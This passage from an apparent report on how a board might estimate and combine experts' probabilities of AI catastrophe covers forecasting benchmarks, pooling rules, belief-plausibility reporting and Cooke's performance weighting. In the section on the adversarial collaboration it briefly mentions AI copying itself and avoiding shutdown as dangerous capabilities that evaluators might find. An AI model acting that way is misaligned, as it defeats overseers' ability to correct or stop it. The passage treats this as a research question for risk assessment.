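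Doing well on a written test does not mean that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, so it would be too simple to replace 0.3% with 1.5%. The organization Active Site tested practical help in a randomized trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared the results with forecasts. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did, although the experts had been more accurate about the AI tests. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

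Their estimates also moved much closer together after they saw the trial and one another's forecasts. The trial may have settled a real disagreement, or the forecasters may have shifted towards the group's view. An uneventful 2028 would hardly help show which explanation is right.

Safeguards changed the estimates by almost as much as capabilities did. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and at 0.4% if the models also had protections against misuse and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. These figures are below 5%, and some are below 1%, but nobody has scored them. They show that experts give different small probabilities for different situations, but not yet whether those probabilities are accurate.

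### Language models as forecasters

In July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly updates with new questions. A board could now ask a model for thousands of estimates at little cost, as AIRO does every week. But ForecastBench does not show that those estimates are reliable below 1%. Its questions come from forecasting platforms and from data series such as stock prices, and it ranks forecasters by a version of the Brier score across all the questions.

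*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that under this score, no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to separate 40% events from 60% events. A forecaster who answers 50% to both loses 0.01 per question, while the one in the earlier example who answers 0.55% to every rare event loses only 0.00002. One ordinary question therefore matters as much as nearly 500 rare ones, so a model can match superforecasters on the benchmark without being able to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

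Errors in recording outcomes make small probabilities even harder to tell apart. Suppose that 1% of questions are recorded with the wrong outcome. Events with a true chance of 0.1% will then appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, and events with a true chance of 1% about 2% of the time. The errors shrink a tenfold difference to less than twofold. They also mean that a forecaster who never goes below 1% can get a better log score than one who gives the true probabilities.

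Developers of forecasting systems have learned to avoid extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, lists capping, which limits how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100%, among the adjustments that improve results. Capping makes sense in a tournament, but a system with a floor of 1% will give the board the same answer for a 0.1% risk as for a 1% risk. Before using a model's estimate, the board should ask whether the developer has set such a floor.

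### Whether yes-or-no forecasts help with extreme losses

The statistician Nassim Taleb has long objected to using forecasting tournaments to assess the risk of disasters. In a 2022 article, he and two colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" when applied to extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant for that purpose. Taleb, Richman and colleagues responded in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

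Taleb and colleagues' main argument is that the chance of passing a threshold says little about how much damage lies beyond it. For a loss *X* and a threshold *K*, they write the expected loss from events beyond the threshold as

*G<sub>K</sub>* = *K* × *P<sub>K</sub>* + ∫<sub>*K*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *P<sub>x</sub>* d*x*

Here *P<sub>K</sub>* is the probability that the loss exceeds *K*. The first term is "probability times damage", with the damage set at the threshold. The second adds the chance of every larger loss. When extreme losses are common enough, the second term can be much larger than the first. A forecaster who knows *P<sub>K</sub>* exactly may then still be unable to estimate the expected loss.

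California's law counts an event with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, but the worst possible event would kill 160 million times as many people. With a threshold this low, a regulator could learn very little about expected deaths from even a good estimate of the chance of passing it.

The board's threshold is different because it is already 10% of humanity, so the toll can be at most ten times larger. If the chance of exceeding a given toll halves each time the toll doubles, up to the whole population, the formula gives expected deaths 3.3 times as high as multiplying the probability by the threshold. That correction is serious but smaller than the tenfold difference between the advisers' estimates. A board that also counts the future generations lost through extinction would need a separate estimate for extinction.

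Taleb and colleagues also show how a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of an event. In their standard model of extreme losses, the probability *P<sub>K</sub>* of a loss greater than *K* is proportional to *K*<sup>−*α*</sup>, and they put *α* well below 1 for wars and pandemics. If *α* were 0.5, a 1% chance of more than 8 million deaths would imply a 0.1% chance of more than 800 million. Two advisers could agree on all these probabilities and still report 1% and 0.1%, if the first had the smaller disaster in mind and the second had the larger.

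Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be for this to happen. When they wrote, no one had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters worked for extreme risks. Scoring the forecasts from the extinction tournament has since added evidence about AI progress, but hardly any about probabilities below 1%.

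They do not accept that a cautious decision-maker can do without probabilities. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology destroys the world, and a rule that blocks a technology whenever such a story exists would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. Somebody therefore has to judge which stories are too improbable to act on, and that judgment is a probability estimate even if nobody writes it down.

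By one rough estimate for ordinary questions, a decision-maker relying on superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases to catch 84% of real threats, compared with 67% for regular forecasters. If the superforecasters' skill carried over to AI catastrophe, which is a generous assumption, an alarm would raise the board's estimate from 0.5% to about 0.84%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 0.16%. Even then, no single alarm could raise the board's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

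Taleb and colleagues are right that a good record on yes-or-no questions about ordinary events does not qualify anyone to estimate extreme ones. They prefer to study the whole distribution of losses and the process behind it. For wars and pandemics, researchers can fit that distribution to centuries of recorded deaths. No such records exist for AI, so a board that took their advice would still have to rely on somebody's judgment about the shape of the distribution. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers are right that the board cannot avoid relying on a probability, but its need for one does not make its advisers better at estimating it.

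## Combining estimates that differ by factors of ten or more

A board that consults several advisers will want a single figure to compare with its risk limit. If the advisers' estimates are close, it hardly matters how the board combines them. But estimates of AI catastrophe can differ by several powers of ten, as they did in the tournament on extinction, and then the choice of formula can determine whether the model gets trained.

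### One panel and four answers

Suppose five experts put the risk from the next model at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The board counts them equally, leaving aside for now whether to give more weight to those who do well on test questions. It could use any of these rules:

- The arithmetic mean adds the *n* probabilities and divides by *n*: (*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*.
- The median is the middle answer once they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even.
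- The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds and takes the *n*th root: *o* = (*o*<sub>1</sub> × … × *o*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. The pooled probability is then *o* / (1 + *o*). Averaging the log odds gives the same result.
- Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which pushes the probability further towards 0 or 1.

The five experts' odds are 1 to 9,999, 1 to 999 (twice), 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 389. Extremizing with *d* = 2 squares this, giving about 1 to 151,000.

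| Rule | Pooled probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 1 in 45 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.26% | 1 in 390 |
| Median | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *d* = 2 | 0.0007% | 1 in 151,000 |

The highest result is about 3,400 times the lowest, even though every method uses the same estimates from the panel. The board's limit is 0.5%, so it would refuse to train if it used the arithmetic mean and go ahead if it used any of the other methods.

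The expert who said 10% accounts for 89% of the arithmetic mean. The other four average 0.30%, which is under the limit. Even on a panel of 20, one answer of 10% would bring the mean to at least 0.5%. The median, by contrast, stays at 0.1% whether the most worried expert says 10% or 90%, so a board that relies on it won't be swayed by a wild guess but will also miss a well-founded warning.

### Averaging probabilities

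Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each rule gives exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose each of the five experts relies on a different theory of how AI will behave, exactly one theory is correct, and the board thinks all five equally likely. The overall risk is then

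0.2 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.2%

A one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right contributes 2 percentage points by itself, however confident the others are.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, adds that averaging log odds can break the rules of probability. Its example has three outcomes, one of which must happen, and three experts who each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

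For small risks, the discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe through a pandemic and 0.01% through a cyberattack, another gives the same figures the other way round, and the two catastrophes can't both happen. Both experts put the total at 1.01%. But if the board averages their log odds for each route and then adds the results, it gets about 0.2%. Averaging probabilities gives 1.01% whether the board averages before or after adding.

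A commenter on the essay objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, the tenth says 1 in 10, and the average of about 1 in 100 makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with the example of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate the odds for a random sequence and get a tiny number, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are the same in both examples, so the board would have to examine the reasons behind the 10% to know whether it is a mistake or is based on better information.

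### Averaging log odds

The case for averaging log odds assumes that experts hold different pieces of evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so an expert who gives one in a billion should have far stronger evidence than one who gives 0.01%. If the most optimistic of the five experts switched from 0.01% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would stay at 2.2%, while averaging log odds would give 0.026%, a tenth of the previous result.

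That sensitivity is useful if the optimist knows something the others don't, but dangerous if they are merely overconfident. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that a single unreliable source can move the average of log odds arbitrarily far, because log odds have no lower limit.

The estimate closest to 0% or 100% is not always the best informed. In the essay's example, a coin is flipped 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Only the second expert claims special knowledge. Likewise, if most people start out thinking a new technology is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, an adviser who says 10% may be relying on more evidence, good or bad, than one who says 0.01%.

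Another advantage of averaging log odds is what statisticians call external Bayesianity, meaning that the board gets the same answer whether it pools the experts' estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a test result is ten times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The geometric mean of odds rises from 0.26% to 2.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 18.7% and updating first gives 12.8%.

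This advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the arithmetic mean also gives 18.7% in either order if the board updates the experts' weights after seeing the result. The board should give the more worried experts more weight, since they thought that result more likely.

Tammet and colleagues show that averaging log odds is exactly right if the experts are all repeating the same evidence, or if two experts with separate evidence both exaggerate it by doubling their log odds. For well-calibrated experts with separate evidence, averaging gives an estimate that is not extreme enough, because separate pieces of evidence should be added rather than averaged.

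### Extremizing

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem using a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody picks a coin at random. Two forecasters each see it come up heads once, so each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined estimate should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and their combined estimate should be 4/5.

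Both forecasters have odds of 2 to 1, and so does their average. Squaring the odds gives 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5, so extremizing with *d* = 2 is correct if they saw different flips and wrong if they saw the same one. Nobody could tell which from the two forecasts alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that more extremizing is appropriate when the experts' information overlaps less.

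Satopää and colleagues expect the best exponent to rise with the number and diversity of forecasters and to fall when they work together or share sources. A team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because each member already uses most of what the team knows. AI experts who read the same papers and follow the same debates are probably in a similar position. When forecasters share some of their evidence, there may be no exponent that is always right. In a simulation by Tammet and colleagues, two sources shared one observation and each had one of its own. The best exponent, 1.2, still left some error.

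Extremizing can also move estimates of rare events in the wrong direction. The usual formula pushes estimates away from 50%, so if a panel thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, the formula moves its estimate closer to zero. That makes sense only if the experts started at 50% and their evidence brought them down. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with separate evidence both arrive at 25%. Their combined estimate should be 10% if they both started at 50%, but 50% if they both started at 10%.

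The board could extremize away from the experts' starting point instead, with *b* as the log odds of that starting point:

extremized log odds = *b* + *d* × (pooled log odds − *b*)

Suppose the five experts all started at 0.1%, so *b* is about −3.00. Their pooled log odds are −2.59, and doubling the distance from −3.00 gives −2.18, or 0.66%. This is above the board's limit and about a thousand times the 0.0007% that the usual formula gives with the same exponent. Hardly anyone can say what they would have thought about AI catastrophe before seeing any evidence, so the board has no sound basis for extremizing in either direction.

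### When one expert says zero

If one of the five experts answers 0%, the product of the odds is zero and so is the geometric mean, whatever the other four say. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which tests ways to combine forecasts from language models, adopts the convention that the pooled forecast is 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1, and applies it to every rule it compares, including the arithmetic mean. Under that convention, one expert who rounds 0.01% down to zero could make the whole panel's estimate 0%.

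Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but the number they choose matters. Suppose the expert who believes 0.01% writes 0%:

| Replacement for 0% | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| One in a million, the lowest value Tammet and colleagues allow | 0.10% |
| 0.1%, as in the test by Satopää and colleagues | 0.41% |
| 1%, as in the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues | 0.64% |

The last replacement puts the panel's combined estimate over the board's limit because the most optimistic expert answered zero instead of giving a very small probability. These replacements did little harm in the original studies, where most questions were about more likely events. The board can avoid the problem by rejecting zero as an answer and asking the expert for the "1 in N" they have in mind.

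### Tests on questions with known outcomes

Satopää and colleagues compared these rules using forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 world events that have since resolved, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali by a set date. Averaging probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging log odds gave 0.128. Their own method, which estimates how much the forecasters' information overlaps and extremizes accordingly, did best with 0.123. The differences are small for 123 events, and they offered the comparison as an illustration rather than a thorough test.

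*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), a larger study with more than 1,300 experts, also favoured extremized log odds. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of the first 30 forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament generally beat the mean. But in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts from an AI system, averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

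None of these results is specific to forecasts below 1%. The superforecasters gave probabilities for 123 events, of which 23 (19%) happened. Forecasting 2.2% for an event with a 0.1% chance worsens the average Brier score by only about 0.0005, so the gap of 0.004 between the two averaging rules must have come from questions with less extreme probabilities.

Counting correct yes-or-no predictions would help even less in choosing a rule. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, averaging probabilities, averaging log odds and multiplying odds all give answers on the same side of 50%, so all three give the same yes-or-no prediction. The rules can lead to different decisions only at other thresholds, such as the board's 0.5%.

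The evidence supports averaging log odds or taking the median for everyday forecasting, but it doesn't settle which rule to use for AI catastrophe. The case for the arithmetic mean is stronger there than its track record suggests, because AI experts share much of their evidence and disagree mostly about how to reason from it. Whichever rule a board uses, it should choose it before seeing the estimates, so that no one can pick a formula to get the decision they want.

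### Two camps after eight weeks of argument

Pooling would matter less if experts could reach agreement through discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it.

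Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold, though many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

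One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned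 group tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

If a board pooled the final estimates, treating everyone in each group as holding that group's median, the arithmetic mean would be 10% and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.7%. The second figure is 14 times the sceptics' estimate and about a twelfth of the concerned group's, so it matches nobody's opinion. The median is also unhelpful. It is 10% with equal groups, but one more sceptic would lower it to 0.12% and one more concerned participant would raise it to 20%. The organizers chose equal groups of people who disagreed strongly, so none of these figures describes AI experts in general.

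A single figure also doesn't tell the board how to react to news. Suppose a test gives a result that the concerned group thought ten times as likely as the sceptics did. A board that had given each group an even chance of being right should now give the concerned group a 91% chance. This raises the weighted average of their estimates from 10% to 18%, even if neither group changes its estimate. A board that knew only the pooled 1.7% could not work this out, so it should ask for both groups' figures and their reasons.

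Readers who commented on a summary of the project interpreted the deadlock differently. One argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. Another thought that the concerned group needed more steps in its argument because it had to explain why the future would differ from the past, while the sceptics could point to history. Both observations are fair, but neither gives the board a reason to settle on a number between the two groups' estimates.

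### Reporting ignorance separately

Part of the trouble may be that a probability combines how strong the evidence is with how much is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping the two separate. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. If you estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, that number doesn't show this range.

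Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. He would have experts report three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

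Ignorance does not appear in the last formula, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability:

| Answer [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.001, 0.999, 0] | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| [0.00001, 0.00999, 0.99] | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |

An adviser who gives the first answer claims to know everything relevant and to have found the danger remote. One who gives the second has almost no evidence, though the little there is points towards safety. Lohn also lets an analyst discount an adviser's answer for unreliability, by shrinking *C* and *N* and moving the difference to ignorance. If the board trusted the first adviser only 1%, the discounted answer would be identical to the second, and the probability would still be 0.1%.

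Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics' 0.1% could stand for [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% for [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. He presents this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the groups did differ in Belief, but nobody asked them. He recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

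Combining such answers again raises the problem of choosing a rule. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders represent certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts contradictions between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

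When no expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds. For the panel of five, that gives a risk of about 1 in 9 trillion, because the rule treats every expert as an independent source of evidence. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn suggests a version of averaging log odds instead. He acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming that there are various rules and they give different results, and that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which they have more practice estimating. He aims to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

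The board still has to decide whether to train, so it needs a rule for handling the ignorance. For the answer with 99% ignorance, Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives 0.1%. Another convention, which Tammet and colleagues describe, splits it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe and gives 49.5%. Using Belief alone would give 0.001%, and using Plausibility would give 99%. The 0.1% and 0.001% figures are below the 0.5% limit, while the other two are above it. Going by Plausibility would also block almost any technology that nobody understands well.

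Reporting ignorance separately is more useful for deciding what to do before the vote. If an adviser reports no ignorance, the board can ask for evidence to support that claim. If an adviser reports 99% ignorance, the board can ask which tests would reduce it and whether the company could run them on its current model before training the next one.

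## Weighting experts by their performance on test questions

On the panel of five, the decision depends on how much weight the board gives to the expert who says 10%. If the other four share the remaining weight equally, the average passes the board's 0.5% limit once that expert has more than about 2% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. The board could set its advisers test questions and give more weight to those who do well.

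The most thoroughly tested way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses including nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

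### From test results to weights

Experts in a classical model study answer both target questions, which the client needs answered, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For one seed question in a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

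For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them.

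Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch between these expected shares, *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the shares *s<sub>i</sub>* that an expert achieves on *N* seed questions:

*R* = 2*N* × Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* ln(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

*R* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *R* at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong.

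A second score, called information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's answer is than an even spread over that interval. Halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles roughly doubles the concentration. The score doesn't depend on whether the expert's range contains the true value, so anyone can raise it by giving narrower ranges.

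The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless accuracy is below a cutoff *α*:

*w* = accuracy × information if accuracy ≥ *α*, and *w* = 0 otherwise

The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The panel's answer to a target question is then the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Cooke includes the cutoff so that, in the long run, experts can maximize their expected score only by stating what they believe. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), critics reply that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, which would always reward honesty. Both sides can be right, because Cooke's argument applies to the long run and experts answer only ten or so seed questions.

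### Three experts and ten seed questions

Suppose experts A, B and C each answer the same ten seed questions. For A, one true value falls in the lowest interval, four in the second, five in the third and none in the highest. The mismatch is

*R* = 2 × [1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 5 × ln(0.5/0.45)] = 1.5

A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 68% of the time, so A's accuracy score is 0.68. The information scores in the table are made up for illustration.

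| Expert | True values in each interval | *R* | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| B | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. Any cutoff above 0.0001 reduces B's weight to zero, however narrow B's ranges are. Even without a cutoff, B's information score would have to be almost 7,000 times A's to make up for the difference in accuracy.

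A and C are both reasonably accurate, so information affects their weights more than accuracy does. C's ranges are about half as wide as A's, so C gets 62% of the weight and A gets 38%. C's accuracy score is slightly lower because C's ranges contained all ten true values, and ranges meant to contain 90% of true values should miss one in ten on average.

Most experts do badly on this test. Of 530 experts in 49 studies, only 140 had an accuracy score of at least 0.05, according to Cooke. The best and worst experts' scores in the same study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

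### Do the weights help on new questions?

Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the seed questions that the analyst used to set them. That is a poor test, because the weights are fitted to those questions. In most studies nobody learns the true answers to the target questions, so researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews earlier attempts at cross-validation. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended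 the analysis to 40.

Testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. The coin comes up heads five times and tails five times, so the experts deserve equal weight. Leaving out one of the tails makes the expert who favours heads look four times as good as the other. The reweighted panel gives the missing tail a probability of 32%, when equal weights would have given it 50%. Over all ten tosses, this makes the panel's forecasts look about 100 times worse than they should.

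Later tests left out several questions at once. In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke, and later Cooke and colleagues, set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the combined score (accuracy times information) with performance weights to the score with equal weights, averaged across studies.

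| Test | Studies in which performance weights did better | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 9 of 14 | not comparable |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014 | 45 of 62 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

If neither method were better, 42 or more wins in 49 studies would happen about once in 5.5 million attempts. The four results in the table are not independent, because their samples overlap. Colson and Cooke counted 54 wins in 73 studies after removing duplicates and studies that Eggstaff's team had split up.

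The gain came from narrower ranges, while accuracy fell slightly. In the largest of the recent tests, the average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither result is bad, but a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, too few to measure accuracy well. Ranges half as wide are worth a small loss of accuracy to someone planning flood defences, but they are less useful to a board concerned mainly with outcomes outside the ranges.

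In 74% of the 75 million test predictions by Eggstaff's team, the performance-weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's. This comparison does not depend on the model's own combined score. The predictions reuse the same seed questions many times, however, so they contain much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether good scores were luck by shuffling answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If the experts in each panel were equally good, we would expect the real panel's average accuracy score to fall in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

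Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, but it is difficult to identify them with so few questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analyst used to set them.

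A board that used such weights for its panel of five advisers could end up relying on only one adviser's estimate. That estimate could be 0.01% or 10%, depending on how the advisers answered three or four seed questions.

### Averaging best guesses

Many surveys ask experts only for a best guess. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts in 40 panels and found that their errors had very fat tails. A few misses were so large that the average error did not stabilize as he added more forecasts. Larger panels tended to have larger average errors, because each additional expert added another chance of an enormous miss.

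Accuracy depends heavily on how analysts combine the answers. In the 49 studies above, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value. Averaging their whole distributions and then taking the median reduced this to 3.8 times with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. On the salmonella question, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200.

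A few extreme cases dominate those averages. Cooke and colleagues also used geometric means, which are much less sensitive to such cases. By this measure, averaging medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions instead of averaging medians. Adding performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

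Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all. This conclusion doesn't apply to averaging five probabilities of catastrophe, because for an event that either happens or doesn't, a probability describes the expert's whole distribution. Taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is therefore the same as using the classical model with equal weights.

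### A catastrophe has no percentiles

The classical model scores the ranges that experts give for quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. Whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question, so it has no 5th or 95th percentile. The board could ask its advisers for a range around the probability, perhaps 0.02% to 2%, but nobody will learn the true probability, so the range could not be scored. The advisers' weights would have to come from a different kind of question. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to the target questions if something particular to the seed questions causes the differences between experts.

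The board could try to turn the catastrophe into a quantity by asking how many people AI will kill by the end of 2031. The probability of more than 800 million deaths would then be far out in the tail of each adviser's distribution, where the classical model is almost uninformative. The model spreads the top 5% of each distribution between the adviser's 95th percentile and the end of the analyst's interval. Suppose the lowest 5th percentile on the panel is 10 deaths and the highest 95th percentile is 100,000. With the usual 10% extension, the interval ends at about 110,000 deaths, or about 250,000 on a logarithmic scale. The panel's combined distribution then gives any larger toll a probability of exactly zero, even if every adviser thinks a larger toll is possible.

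The analyst could extend the interval to 8 billion, but then the analyst's choice would largely determine the probability of a catastrophe. The three percentiles don't specify the chance of tolls far above the highest one. For example, two advisers might both give 10,000 deaths as their 95th percentile. One thinks that the chance of exceeding a toll halves each time the toll doubles, which implies about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of more than 800 million deaths. The other thinks that it halves each time the toll quadruples, which implies about a 1 in 5,700 chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of almost 300, but they would get the same weight if they also gave the same percentiles on the seed questions.

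Asking for a 99.9th percentile would make the advisers state their views about the tail, but seed questions could hardly check the answers. Suppose true values exceed one adviser's 99.9th percentiles 1% of the time, ten times as often as they should. That adviser would still have an 82% chance of no such misses on 20 seed questions, compared with 98% for an adviser whose percentiles are right. The better adviser would therefore be only 1.2 times as likely to have no misses.

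By the earlier calculation, separating a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk takes about 630 independent outcomes. The 49 studies had 580 seed questions in total, so one adviser would have to answer more questions than all the studies contained. Ten questions are barely enough to check the 5% tails. An expert whose ranges miss three of ten true values, when one miss is expected, can still have an accuracy score of 0.31.

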